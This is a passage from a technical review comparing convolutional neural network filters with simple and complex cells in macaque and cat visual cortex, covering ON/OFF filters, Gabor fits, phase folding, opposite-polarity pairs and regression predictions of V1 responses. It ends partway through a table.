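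Splitting the layers and adding filters with fixed shapes raised average accuracy over six runs from 40.8 to 44.4 percent on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Adding an ordinary layer or a shortcut connection instead gave at most 42.1 percent. Splitting the layers but learning the extra filters from scratch gave 41.3 percent, so the fixed shapes mattered, and training didn't produce them on its own. When the extra filters started with these shapes and training could change them, they kept the shapes, and accuracy reached 44.5 percent.

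The improvement may not depend on having both ON and OFF filters. In a bachelor's thesis, *Augmenting Convolutional Neural Networks with Kernels Inspired by the Early Visual System*, Rovoletto (2022) repeated the experiment in different software and got nearly the same gain, with accuracy rising from 41.7 to 45.6 percent. When he put the ON filter in both branches, accuracy still averaged 45.5 percent over four runs, but with only the ON branch it fell to 42 percent. He concluded that the OFF filter was redundant and that the gain came from the split into two branches.

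The data support his conclusion about the OFF filter better than his conclusion about the split, since Babaiee and colleagues' network with a split and learned filters had barely improved. Removing a branch to make his single-branch network also removed that branch's trained filters. The rectification account predicts that the OFF filter is redundant here, because in Babaiee and colleagues' equations neither response passes through a rectifier before it joins its branch. The second filter therefore adds no information, as with opposite depthwise filters in ConvNeXt.

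Rovoletto also tried fixed line detectors at four orientations, modelled on simple cells. A network with these detectors reached 44.6 percent, against 43.5 percent for a control network of the same width, but the control runs varied by more than that difference. Adding the line detectors to the centre-surround filters gave no reliable further gain. He set the detectors' weights by hand and used few variants, so these results are weak evidence of what a full bank of Gabor filters could do.

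### What greater robustness can show

The ON and OFF filters had their largest effects under conditions that were absent from training. Babaiee and colleagues trained networks on photographs of objects under one kind of lighting, then added noise that turned random pixels black or white. At the highest noise level, the standard network classified 22.8 percent of images correctly, while the network with ON and OFF filters classified 71.8 percent correctly. Under new lighting, the gains were smaller, ranging from 3 to 10 percentage points. In one condition, another network with a fixed centre-surround filter of only one polarity did better than the network with both.

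They also tested polarity by training a standard network and a network with ON and OFF filters on handwritten digits in one contrast, then testing both on the same digits with light and dark swapped. Both networks classified 99.1 percent of the original digits correctly. On the reversed digits, the standard network's accuracy fell to 29.0 percent, while the network with ON and OFF filters still reached 93.9 percent.

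The standard network probably had detectors for both polarities, because reading ordinary digits requires them. A dark stroke on a light page has a light–dark edge on its left side and a dark–light edge on its right, and reversing the contrast only swaps the two. The network may therefore have had all the edge filters it needed, but its later layers had never learned that the swapped arrangement stands for the same digit.

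The explanation that Babaiee and colleagues give is that the ON filter extracts from a reversed digit what the OFF filter extracts from the original. This is exactly true, because the weights of each filter sum to zero:

$$K * (255 - x) = -K * x$$

Here $x$ is the image, $K$ is the ON filter, and the star stands for applying the filter at every position. Each branch has its own trained weights, and after the exchange it receives the signal the other branch was trained on. The identity can explain the 93.9 percent only if the two branches learned to process their inputs in similar ways. The zero sum may also contribute by removing the uniform background, which changes most when the contrast flips.

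Rovoletto measured only ordinary accuracy, so the network with two ON filters was never tested on the reversed digits. If it classified them as well as the original design, the benefit would come from the centre-surround shape and not from having both polarities. Finding out whether the standard network lacks a polarity requires looking at its filters, because a network can compute a feature in its first layer and still fail a test that depends on how later layers use that feature.

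## Comparing the tuning of units and neurons

Physiologists characterise a neuron by its responses to chosen stimuli, and researchers can show the same stimuli to a network. This approach, known as in-silico physiology, lets researchers score units and neurons on the same scales. It also works in deeper layers, where the weights no longer apply to pixels. But most standard measures give a unit and its exact negative the same score, so they cannot distinguish the two members of an opposite-polarity pair.

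### Testing a unit with gratings

The usual stimulus is a grating that drifts across the receptive field. The experimenter presents it at many orientations and plots the average response to each, which gives a tuning curve. The orientation bandwidth is the curve's full width at half its peak height. If the response is strongest for vertical stripes and falls by half when the stripes turn 20° either way, the bandwidth is 40°. Some studies report half this width or measure at another height, so bandwidths from different papers are not always comparable.

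Circular variance uses the whole curve instead of the part around the peak. For responses $r_k$ at orientations $\theta_k$, it is

$$V = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_k r_k\, e^{2i\theta_k}\right|}{\sum_k r_k}$$

Circular variance measures how selectively a unit or neuron responds to orientation. It treats each response as a vector whose length is the strength of the response and whose angle is twice the orientation. Doubling the angle makes 0° and 180° count as the same orientation. The score is 1 minus the length of the vector sum divided by the total of the responses. A unit that responds to only one orientation scores 0, and a unit that responds equally to all of them scores 1. Responses of 10, 4, 2 and 4 at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135° give 1 − 8/20 = 0.6.

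The experimenter then varies the spatial frequency, which is the number of stripe cycles per degree of the visual field (or per pixel). Researchers usually give the bandwidth of the response in octaves, or doublings of frequency. If the response falls to half its peak at 2 and at 4 cycles per degree, the bandwidth is one octave.

Next, the experimenter records the response over time while the best grating drifts past. A simple cell fires in bursts as the light stripes cross its ON regions, while a complex cell fires more steadily. The modulation ratio, F1/F0, measures this difference. F0 is the mean response, and F1 is the amplitude of the part that rises and falls once per stripe cycle. Ringach classified a cell as simple if the ratio was above 1 and as complex otherwise. The table gives the ratio for units whose weighted sum swings between −10 and 10 as the grating drifts.

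| Unit | F0 | F1 | F1/F0 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no bias | 3.18 | 5 | 1.57 | simple |
| Its exact negative | 3.18 | 5 | 1.57 | simple |
| ReLU, bias of −5 | 1.09 | 1.95 | 1.79 | simple |
| Sum of the opposite pair | 6.37 | 0 | 0 | complex |
| ReLU, bias of +15 | 15 | 10 | 0.67 | complex |

The sum of the opposite pair counts as complex even though its response drops to zero twice in every cycle. A low ratio is therefore better evidence that a cell ignores polarity than that it tolerates changes in position. The unit with a bias of +15 also counts as complex, even though it follows the grating's polarity perfectly, because its high resting output raises the mean. Subtracting the response to a blank screen before computing the ratio would correct this.

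The unit and its exact negative have the same bandwidths and modulation ratio. Reversing the polarity of a drifting grating is the same as delaying it by half a cycle, so the two units give the same responses half a cycle apart, and their tuning curves for orientation and frequency are identical. Their responses to stationary gratings at several phases would distinguish them, as would the timing of their responses to a drifting grating, but the bandwidths and modulation ratio don't include this information.

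### Fitting the receptive field

To compare phases, researchers fit a Gabor function to each receptive field. For a first-layer filter, they adjust the function to minimise its squared difference from the weights. For a neuron, they have to estimate the receptive field first. Ringach showed anaesthetised macaques a random sequence of gratings that varied in orientation, frequency and phase. A weighted sum of such gratings can reproduce a receptive field, so he could use the neuron's response to each grating as an estimate of that grating's weight.

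Even a small error in position can greatly change the measured phase. For a cell that prefers 4 cycles per degree, each cycle spans 15 minutes of arc (a quarter of a degree), so an eye movement of 2 minutes shifts the phase by 48°. Ringach discarded 37 of 107 measurements because the eyes moved or the fit changed between the two halves of the data. For the remaining 70 cells, the confidence interval for the phase was typically about 9° wide. He also excluded cells whose phase changed during the response, most of which were selective for the direction of motion.

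Two numbers describe the shape of a field regardless of its size, orientation and phase:

$$n_x = \sigma_x f, \qquad n_y = \sigma_y f$$

Here $f$ is the spatial frequency, and $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the widths of the envelope across and along the stripes. A field with a $\sigma_x$ of 0.1° and an $f$ of 4 cycles per degree has an $n_x$ of 0.4. Round blobs have values near zero, while fields with several long stripes have larger values. In macaques, the two numbers rose together, so fields with more stripes also tended to have longer stripes.

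### Independent components and macaque cells

*Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells* (van Hateren and van der Schaaf, 1998) compares five properties of the filters that ICA learns with published recordings from macaques. ICA learned the filters from patches of 18 by 18 pixels taken from 4,212 photographs, with about 120,000 patches in a typical run.

| Property | Filters compared with cells |
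|---|---|
| Spatial frequency bandwidth | no significant difference |
| Orientation bandwidth | no significant difference, though the filters peaked at 20–30° and the cells at 30–40° |
| Length | distributions of similar shape after rescaling |
| Aspect ratio | no significant difference |
| Preferred spatial frequency | strong mismatch |

The mismatch arose because nearly all the ICA filters were close to the finest scale the pixel grid allows, whereas simple cells cover a wide range of scales. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf thought moving images might resolve the mismatch, because a preliminary analysis of video had produced many coarser filters.

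The four matches are weaker than they look. The photographs, at about 2 minutes of arc per pixel, were coarser than the sampling of the primate fovea, so the researchers rescaled the filter lengths to fit the cells and could compare only the shapes of the two distributions. To estimate the cells' aspect ratios, they assumed that each envelope was three times as wide as its central stripe. They also used the variation between sets of photographs as the margin of error for the filters, and this variation was so large that a test would reject few models. For example, photographs of grass and reeds by the water gave quite different orientation bandwidths from photographs taken in a wood.

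In early runs, about 30 percent of the filters had no orientation. Van Hateren and van der Schaaf considered them artefacts of the pixel grid and left them out. But many macaque cells have blob-like fields and broad orientation tuning, and Ringach found that ICA and sparse coding don't account for them. He plotted $n_x$ and $n_y$ for van Hateren's oriented ICA filters, for a set of sparse-coding fields and for his own cells. Nearly all the ICA filters had similar values, so they were roughly one shape at different sizes, orientations and positions. The sparse-coding fields were more varied. The fields in both sets had too many stripes compared with the cells, and neither set included a substantial group of blobs.

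ICA filters could match the bandwidths of macaque cells and still fail Ringach's comparison partly because a comparison of bandwidths tends to leave out the blob-like cells that the theories fail to predict. A Gabor function has a bandwidth of about 0.9 octaves when $n_x$ is 0.6 and about 1.5 octaves when $n_x$ is 0.4. When $n_x$ is below about 0.19, an even field responds to uniform light at more than half its peak response. Its tuning curve then has no lower half-height point, so the cell has no bandwidth in octaves. The two studies also used different cells and methods of measurement.

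Ringach thought it was too early to reject either theory. The predicted fields depend on the images, their preprocessing and the learning algorithm, and nobody had explored these choices thoroughly.

### How folding the phase removes polarity

The phases of Ringach's cells fell into two clusters, one for even fields and one for odd (p < 0.02 in a test against a single cluster). Sharply tuned cells tended to have odd fields, while blob-like cells tended to have even ones, since a round blob is necessarily even. The clusters were unexpected because studies in cats had found phases spread evenly. Ringach suggested that most of the cat studies had measured phase less precisely, because they used one-dimensional profiles or did not control for eye movements, but he acknowledged that the two species might differ.

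His phases run only from 0° to 90°, because he folded the full circle into a quarter of it:

$$\hat\varphi = \arg\left(|\cos\varphi| + i\,|\sin\varphi|\right)$$

Phases of 30°, 150°, 210° and 330° all become 30°. Ringach's reason was that mirroring a field or reversing its sign doesn't change its basic shape. That suits a study of shape, but it discards the difference between the two members of an opposite-polarity pair. Consider two populations of 80 cells that share an orientation, wavelength and position:

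| Population | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Folded to 0° | Folded to 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cell has an opposite | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Every cell has an opposite | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

The folded counts are identical, so agreement on folded phase is not evidence for or against pairs. Ringach made his folded data public as a benchmark for theories, and anyone who compares a model with the data has to fold the model's phases too. ICA filters have no definite polarity to compare even before folding because, as van Hateren and van der Schaaf point out, the sign of each filter is arbitrary.

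Gao and colleagues made such a comparison with the filters they had trained on shifted images. Gabor functions fitted these filters well, with an average $r^2$ of 0.96. The average frequency bandwidth was 1.13 octaves, compared with a median of 1.4 in earlier macaque recordings. The folded phases clustered near 0° and 90°, which Gao and colleagues describe as consistent with Ringach's cells. But the model's units have signed outputs and don't need opposites, and in a version trained on band-pass filtered images, most paired units differ in phase by about 90°. A model can therefore pass the folded-phase test without needing opposite pairs.

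### Three versions of AlexNet

*Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (Parthasarathy, Hénaff and Simoncelli, 2023) compares Ringach's cells with the first-layer filters of three AlexNets trained in different ways. The first network had standard training in labeling photographs. The second had adversarial training, which makes small changes to the images to mislead the network. The early layers of the third were trained separately and without labels. Its first layer received two slightly different versions of the same small image patch and learned to give them similar outputs, while keeping different features uncorrelated.

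Parthasarathy and colleagues fitted Gabor functions to greyscale versions of the 64 filters in each network and removed the filters that fitted badly. None of the networks reproduced the macaque distribution of folded phases. The layerwise network came closest to the two clusters and to the spread of $n_x$ and $n_y$, including the blobs near zero. The ordinary network's filters tended to have stripes that were too fine and bandwidths that were too narrow. Parthasarathy and colleagues judged the fits from plots and presented them as a brief exploration. With at most 64 filters per network, retraining from a different starting point might change a close ranking.

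The layerwise network would be a good place to count pairs of opposite edge filters because its training images did not include left–right flips, which can by themselves favour such pairs. If its vertical edge filters still had opposites, flipping could not be the cause. The fitted functions already contain the phases needed for the count, provided the phases are read before they are folded.

Some networks match the recorded distributions because their designers built them in. VOneNet, one of the models that Parthasarathy and colleagues used for comparison, starts with 128 simple and 128 complex units. Its designers drew the Gabor parameters of these units from distributions measured in macaque V1. Its match with the recordings is therefore not evidence that training produces V1-like tuning.

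### Learning to predict video

*Hierarchical temporal prediction captures motion processing along the visual pathway* (Singer, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) applied the grating tests to deeper layers. The first stage of the network learned to predict the next frame of wildlife videos from the previous five. Each of the three later stages learned to predict the activity of the stage below it. Every unit rectifies its output.

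Units in the first stage developed round ON or OFF centres, often with surrounds of the opposite sign. This result depended on a penalty for large weights, which Singer and colleagues set slightly higher than was best for prediction. With a weaker penalty, the first stage developed oriented fields instead. In the main version of the network, oriented units appeared in the second stage. The researchers compared the second, third and fourth stages with published recordings from macaque V1.

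| Median | Macaque V1 | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation bandwidth | 23.5° | 37.5° |
| Circular variance, simple | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Circular variance, complex | 0.66 | 0.85 |

The network's simple units were about as selective for orientation as macaque simple cells, as measured by circular variance, but its complex units were much less selective than complex cells. The distribution of modulation ratios had two peaks in both the network and the macaque data. This agreement may partly reflect how the researchers grouped the units. They pooled three stages because no single stage corresponds to V1. Most oriented units in the second stage were simple, and the share of complex units rose in later stages, so pooling them would help produce two peaks. The researchers also excluded simple units whose receptive fields did not fit a Gabor function well, so the simple units they compared already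 resembled V1 cells in one respect.

Singer and colleagues also compared combinations of properties, and found that circular variance rose and fell with the modulation ratio in a similar way in the network and in V1. This is a stricter test than comparing the two properties separately, because two populations can have the same proportions of simple cells and sharply tuned cells but differ in how many of their simple cells are sharply tuned.

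Their control networks strengthen the comparison. When the same architecture learned to reproduce the current frame instead of predicting the next one, it produced about 2 percent as many simple units as the original network and no complex ones. When it learned to predict from videos with their frames in random order, it produced about 4 percent as many simple units and 13 percent as many complex ones. The architecture alone therefore doesn't produce V1-like tuning. The controls don't test polarity, since drifting gratings give the same values for two units of opposite polarity.

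### A shape test from beyond V1

Physiologists use more complicated stimuli for later visual areas. V4 lies midway between V1 and the areas that represent whole objects, and many of its neurons respond to a particular curve at a particular place on an object's outline. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed AlexNet the same 362 shapes that physiologists had shown to V4 neurons. They fitted each unit's responses with the model that physiologists use for V4, in which a neuron prefers a certain curvature at a certain angle from the shape's centre.

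The model fitted many units about as well as it fitted V4 neurons. According to the model, one second-layer unit preferred a sharp point at the upper left, and the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.78 with the unit's responses. When Pospisil and colleagues moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit still responded at 87 percent of its maximum strength, but its preferences among the shapes were almost unrelated to its earlier ones. V4 neurons usually keep their preferences when a shape moves within the receptive field. In photographs, lines at one orientation produced the unit's strongest responses, whether or not they belonged to an object's outline, so the unit was detecting something simpler than its V4-like responses to centred shapes suggested.

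Units in deeper layers matched V4 better on both tests. The best unit, in the seventh layer, had a correlation of 0.77 with the curvature model and scored 0.91 out of 1 for keeping its preferences when the shapes moved. Training mattered too. In an untrained AlexNet, only about 14 percent of the units had correlations above 0.5, and none matched the best V4 neurons.

Two problems with this comparison also affect tests of V1. The first is that a neuron's response to the same stimulus varies between presentations, which lowers its correlation with any model, while a network unit's response doesn't vary. Pospisil and colleagues found that the curvature model fitted most layers of AlexNet somewhat better than V4 before they corrected for this variability, but fitted V4 better than any layer afterwards. The second is stimulus size. Most first-layer units scored poorly because the shapes were too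 large for their receptive fields, so their low scores aren't evidence that they lack any particular tuning.

The stimuli can also leave out what a unit responds to best. For the most V4-like units in the sixth and seventh layers, the best photograph produced a response four to five times as strong as the best shape did. All the shapes were white on black, so the experiment couldn't show whether a light-preferring unit has a dark-preferring counterpart. Pospisil and colleagues assumed that black shapes on white would have revealed more units that prefer dark.

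### The same formula with different partners

The similarity index for cat neurons and the cosine for AlexNet's filters share a formula, but their values aren't directly comparable because the pairs were chosen differently. Each neuron was paired with a neighbour found by chance, whereas each filter was paired with the most opposite of the other 95. This may be why AlexNet's first layer reached about −1 and no pair of cat neurons came near that value in the full maps, so the difference doesn't establish that cortex lacks opposite pairs.

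Applying each selection rule to the other kind of population could make a fully paired layer of filters look unpaired, and cells with no tendency to pair look almost perfectly paired. If a layer of 96 filters consists of 48 exact opposite pairs, two filters picked at random have a 1 in 95 chance of being a true pair. In 66 such picks, the number of neighbouring pairs in the cat study, there is about a 50 percent chance of finding no true pair. If 96 cells share an orientation, wavelength and position but have random phases, a search for each cell's most opposite partner would typically find one within about 2° of exact opposition, with a cosine below −0.99.

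The real samples are less extreme than these examples. Neighbouring cells in cortex usually share an orientation, so they match more closely than randomly chosen filters would. AlexNet's filters are so varied that each has far fewer than 95 plausible partners. The two sets of values also differ in other ways.

| | Cat neurons | AlexNet filters |
|---|---|---|
| Partner | neighbour picked up by the electrode | most opposite of 95 filters |
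| Position | location in the visual field | location within the filter's window |
| What the full comparison covers | space and time | space and colour |
| Source of the field | estimate from spikes | exact weights |
| Summary of the full comparison | median absolute value | histogram of signed values |

Taking the absolute value also makes an index of −0.9 count the same as one of 0.9, so the median of 0.22 for adult cats doesn't show whether opposite or similar pairs were more common. The signed phase profiles and fitted phases from the same study are more useful.

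### A fair test of pairing

A fair comparison would start by measuring units and neurons in the same way. Researchers could convert a network's filters to greyscale, show the units the bars or gratings that physiologists use, add noise comparable to neurons' variability, and fit Gabor functions to the resulting maps. For neurons, they would use the spatial map at the time of the strongest response, as Ringach did. They would keep the full 360° of phase for both.

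The next step is to align the fields by the centres of their fitted envelopes, because shifting two fields until they look as opposite as possible would create false pairs. A field with an $n_x$ of 0.4 has a similarity of about −0.68 to a copy of itself moved by half a stripe cycle, and the similarity is about −0.84 for an $n_x$ of 0.6. Alignment is harmless in a convolutional network because the network applies every filter at many positions. In cortex, however, two cells with widely separated centres respond to different parts of the image, so the test should include only pairs whose centres nearly coincide.

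The group of cells and the group of filters should also be the same size, because a larger group is more likely to contain near-opposites by chance. The table gives the probability that a cell has at least one partner with a cosine below −0.9 when phases are random and everything else matches.

| Cells in the group | Chance of a partner below −0.9 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 14% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 20 | 95% |

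Since the cat recordings are of pairs of cells, the simplest approach is to sample filters in pairs too. Researchers would repeatedly pick two filters at random from those with similar orientations and spatial frequencies, and measure their phase difference. They could then compare the distribution with the phase differences that DeAngelis and colleagues reported. If they had recordings of many simple cells in one column, they could also find the cell closest to opposite in phase to each one, and compare the results with the same search in equally large groups of filters.

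Both populations also need a random baseline, which the AlexNet search lacked. This baseline keeps the shape of each fitted field but shuffles the phases among fields of similar shape. Shuffling the measured phases is better than drawing new ones evenly from 0° to 360°, because the measured phases may cluster. If macaque cells clustered tightly at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° in equal numbers, about a quarter of otherwise matching pairs would be opposite in phase by chance. Shuffling only among similar shapes prevents a round blob from receiving an odd phase, which would turn it into a different kind of field.

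A study should report how far the share of pairs near −1 exceeds this baseline, and also the share near 1. A preference for opposites should raise the share near −1, while a tendency for neighbours to share a phase should raise the share near 1. If the excess near −1 appeared in networks but not in V1, the two populations would represent polarity differently, though individual filters could still closely resemble simple cells.

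## Predicting recorded responses from network units

Gratings and fitted Gabor functions describe a neuron with a few numbers, such as its bandwidth and phase. Matching those numbers is easier for a model than predicting how strongly the neuron will fire in response to each of thousands of photographs. Networks predict these responses better than the textbook models of V1, but they usually do so by combining many units, so a good prediction doesn't show that any single unit resembles the neuron.

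### Two ways to build a predictor

*Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (Cadena, Denfield and colleagues, 2019) compared the two main methods on the same neurons. In the data-driven method, researchers train a network from scratch on the recordings. Its early layers compute features shared by all the neurons, and it predicts each neuron's responses using a separate set of weights on those features.

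In regression mapping, researchers take a network that has already learned another task, usually object recognition, and leave its weights alone. They show it the images that the animal saw and predict each neuron's response from a weighted sum of the units in one layer. In the version that Cadena and colleagues used, the predicted firing rate for an image $x$ is

$$r(x) = \exp\left(\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x) + b\right)$$

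where $\phi_i(x)$ is the output of one unit at one position. The exponential keeps the rate positive. Only the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ are fitted to the neuron.

The regression from the best layer had 25,601 parameters per neuron, more than the number of images, so without restrictions it could reproduce the training responses and still predict new ones badly. Cadena and colleagues therefore penalised solutions that used many units, many features or scattered positions. The model explained 52 percent of the explainable variance with these penalties and 33 percent without them. In the penalised fits, 20 of the layer's 256 features carried 82 percent of the squared weight on average, so predicting a neuron still took far more than one unit.

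### Held-out images and the noise ceiling

A flexible model can memorise its training data, so researchers measure its accuracy on images that were not used to fit it. In *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019) used 66 percent of their images to set the weights, 14 percent to decide when to stop training and the remaining 20 percent to measure accuracy. They chose the network's design using 37 neurons from one recording session and tested it on 355 neurons from other sessions.

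Even a perfect model can't predict everything, because a neuron responds differently each time it sees the same image. The noise ceiling is the best score that this variability allows. Suppose the neuron's average response varies between images with variance $S$, and its responses to repeats of one image vary with variance $N$. If researchers average $n$ repeats, the highest correlation a model can reach is

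$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{S}{S + N/n}}$$

With $S = 4$ and $N = 12$, the ceiling is 0.5 for single responses and 0.93 for averages of 20 responses. A model that correlates at 0.4 with single responses has therefore reached 80 percent of the ceiling, although 0.4 looks poor.

Some studies divide the correlation by its ceiling, and others report the share of explainable variance that the model explains, which is roughly the square of that ratio. A normalised correlation of 0.7 is therefore equivalent to an explained share of about 49 percent.

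### How well networks predict V1

In *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* (2024), Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues recorded from area 17 (the cat's V1) and the neighbouring area 18 in cats. The table lists the best model in each study.

| Study | Animals | Neurons | Stimuli | Noise-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadena and colleagues | awake macaques | 166 | 1,450 photographs and textures made from them | 51.6% of explainable variance |
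| Kindel and colleagues | anaesthetised macaques | 355 | 270 photographs | correlation of 0.556 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | anaesthetised cats | 104 (area 17), 64 (area 18) | sequences drawn from 11,250 photographs | 46.5% and 53.9% of explainable variance |

Each study chose its neurons differently, so the scores should not be read as a ranking. Cadena and colleagues kept only neurons for which the image accounted for at least 15 percent of the variance in the response. Kindel and colleagues kept every neuron, and their average corresponds to at least 31 percent of explainable variance. For their neurons that fired more than 5 spikes per second, the correlation was 0.69, or about 48 percent. Much of the gap between the two macaque studies may therefore come from how the neurons were selected. Nguyen and colleagues excluded unreliable neurons and those that their model predicted worst, which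 raises the average slightly.

Some of Kindel's 355 "neurons" are small clusters of cells that the electrode could not separate. If a light-left cell and its dark-left neighbour were recorded as one, they would look like a complex cell that responds to both polarities.

Cadena and colleagues also fitted older models to the same responses:

| Model | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|
| One linear filter and an output nonlinearity | 16.3% |
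| First layer of VGG-19 | 31% |
| Network with one convolutional layer, trained on the neurons | 34.5% |
| Gabor filters plus energy terms from quadrature pairs | 45.6% |
| Network with three convolutional layers, trained on the neurons | 49.8% |
| Fifth layer of VGG-19 | 51.6% |

The first layer of VGG-19, an image classifier with 16 convolutional layers, has the network's simplest filters but scored low at predicting V1 responses. Those filters are only 3 pixels wide, less than a tenth of a degree at the scale Cadena and colleagues used. Units in the fifth layer cover about 0.68 degrees, close to the size expected of the recorded receptive fields. The first layer's low score therefore doesn't show how well the much larger Gabor-like filters in AlexNet would predict V1. When the team fed in the images at a lower resolution, so that every unit covered more of the scene, the fourth layer did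 nearly as well as the fifth.

Cadena and colleagues concluded that V1 is more than a bank of Gabor filters and that the best models need at least four nonlinear steps. The first conclusion is well supported, though the Gabor model trails by only 6 percentage points. I would put less weight on the number of steps, since the network with three convolutional layers came within 2 points of VGG-19.

The macaque studies conflict on which method is better. Regression from VGG-19 slightly beat the data-driven network in Cadena's data, while Kindel and colleagues' own network, with two convolutional layers, beat regression from the similar VGG-16. This is surprising because Kindel had far fewer images, and Cadena found that regression needs less data, since it did as well with a fifth of the images. Differences in the penalties or image scale could explain the conflict, since both had large effects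 in Cadena's tests.

### Thresholds and complicated patterns

In *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns* (2018), Zhang, Lee and colleagues asked which components make networks predict neural responses well. They used calcium imaging, which tracks activity through a fluorescent signal, to record 1,142 neurons in one awake macaque and 979 in another. The first monkey saw 9,500 black-and-white patterns, including bars, gratings, curves, corners and crosses, and the second saw about half of them. The researchers modeled each neuron with its own small network, which had nine filters, a ReLU, max-pooling and a weighted sum.

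These networks predicted responses better than Gabor models of simple and complex cells, and better than generalised linear models, which take a weighted sum of pixels or of fixed functions of them. In the first monkey, the advantage over the generalised linear models was 34 percent for neurons that responded well to bars and gratings, and 52 percent for neurons that responded more than twice as strongly to some other pattern.

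When the team replaced the ReLU, half-squaring worked about equally well, but squaring or taking the absolute value worked worse. Both discard polarity, apart from the effect of any bias, so the result suggests that polarity matters to many of these neurons. It is not conclusive, because a threshold also removes weak responses and the patterns had no contrast-reversed versions.

Wu, Rockwell and colleagues (2021), in *Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*, used the same recordings and fixed the first layer's filters in advance. Filters from a form of sparse coding that also produces corners and curves predicted the neurons' responses better than Gabor filters did, especially for neurons that preferred complicated patterns. Some V1 neurons may therefore not match any of a network's edge detectors well, whatever the detectors' polarity.

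### Polarity inside the fitted models

Researchers can use a fitted model in place of the neuron for experiments that would take too long in an animal. Cadena and colleagues ran Gabor patches through their data-driven model of each neuron, found the orientation and frequency that gave the strongest response, and then varied the phase. They fitted a cosine to the responses and divided its amplitude by its average level. The result is near 1 for a simple cell and near 0 for a complex cell.

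Only 16 percent of the neurons scored above 0.3. At 0.3, the responses to the preferred patch and its reverse are 1.3 and 0.7 times the average, so the reversed patch still produces 54 percent of the preferred response. Another 28 percent of the neurons scored below 0.04, where reversing the patch changes the response by less than 8 percent. On this evidence, few of these macaque neurons are as selective for polarity as a rectified filter, whereas Hubel and Wiesel classed about three quarters of their cat cells as simple. However, these responses to Gabor patches were predicted by a model rather than recorded, and the model explains only half of the explainable variance for photographs.

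Like the modulation ratio, this score is the same for a neuron and its exact negative.

The model that Nguyen and colleagues built has a single parameter for the range from simple to complex. It applies one filter at every position, passes each result $x$ through a function $G$, and adds up the outputs under a bell-shaped set of weights. A final nonlinearity gives the firing rate. $G$ leaves positive values alone and multiplies negative ones by $\alpha$, which is the same as

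$$G(x) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}\,x + \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\,|x|$$

The first term keeps the sign and the second discards it. At $\alpha = 1$ only the signed term remains, and the model is a standard simple cell. At $\alpha = -1$ only the absolute value remains. At $\alpha = 0$ the two terms have equal weight, which makes the function a ReLU. The model can still behave like a complex cell in this case, because summing the signed term over many positions blurs its light and dark regions together.

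Among the 29 neurons also tested with gratings, $\alpha$ had a correlation of 0.84 with the modulation ratio. Its values across all 168 neurons did not divide significantly into two groups, which suggests that the cells form a continuum from selective to indifferent. An opposite-polarity partner makes most sense for cells near the simple-cell end.

Before correction for noise, the predictions explained 21.9 percent of the variance for complex cells and 44.3 percent for simple cells. Complex cells also responded less consistently, and after correction the figures were 41.4 and 55.3 percent. The correction probably raises the figure for complex cells too much. Nguyen and colleagues set the ceiling, the score that counts as 100 percent, by using the response to one repetition to predict the average of the other 19, which is itself noisy. If the noise is independent between repetitions, a perfect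 model would score about 124 percent for a neuron with the complex cells' average reliability and about 109 percent for one with the simple cells' average.

### A perfect prediction without a matching unit

Regression can hide a missing polarity completely. Let $x$ be a filter's response to an image, positive when the light side is on the left. A recorded neuron prefers the reverse and fires at a rate of $[-x]_+$. The network has only two units: a light-left unit, $[x]_+$, and one that responds to either polarity, $|x|$. The regression gives the second unit a weight of 1 and the first a weight of −1, and

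$$|x| - [x]_+ = [-x]_+$$

for every image. For $x = -3$ this is $3 - 0 = 3$, and for $x = 3$ it is $3 - 3 = 0$. The prediction is perfect on held-out images too, yet neither unit has the neuron's tuning. If $x$ follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the neuron's correlation with $|x|$ is about 0.52 and its correlation with $[x]_+$ is about −0.47.

The filters of the Gabor model in Cadena's comparison have signed outputs, so the model can also predict cells of both polarities without pairs of opposite filters.

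If the regression allowed only non-negative weights, its best score in the example would be 0.52, which would reveal the missing polarity. But V1 neurons also receive inhibition, so banning negative weights could lead researchers to reject a correct model.

### Matching units one to one

One-to-one matching pairs each neuron with a different unit so that the average correlation is as high as possible. A looser version, semi-matching, pairs each neuron with the unit it correlates with most, even if that unit is already paired with another neuron.

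Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, used both on pairs of artificial networks, giving a yardstick for comparisons with cortex. They trained four networks closely modelled on AlexNet on the same photographs, each from a different random starting point. Each network classified 58.6 to 58.9 percent of test images correctly. In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1, but the worst were near 0.3 even under semi-matching. The first layer still matched better on average than any other.

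Some first-layer filters in one network have no close counterpart in its twin, so it would be unreasonable to expect every V1 neuron to have a close counterpart in a network. Some filters may lack a match because Li and colleagues compared units at the same place in the layer, which could miss similar filters whose patterns are a few pixels apart within their windows. They also suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same group of features, such as six filters in one and five in the other, which leaves one filter without a partner.

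Other measures compare whole populations rather than individual units. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) computes how similar a system's responses to each pair of images are, and compares these similarities between two systems. A rotation replaces the units with weighted mixtures of them but preserves every distance between the responses to different images, so it doesn't change the CKA value. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, point out that most popular measures share this property and so miss the tuning of single units. They illustrate this by showing AlexNet's 64 first-layer filters before and after a random rotation, which turns each filter into a mixture of all 64 originals.

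For example, rotating an opposite pair of rectified units by 45 degrees gives $x$ and $|x|$, up to scale, so CKA gives the pair the same score as one signed unit plus one that ignores polarity. The table shows each measure for three small examples, again with $x$ normally distributed.

| Neurons | Network units | Regression | CKA | Semi-matching | One-to-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
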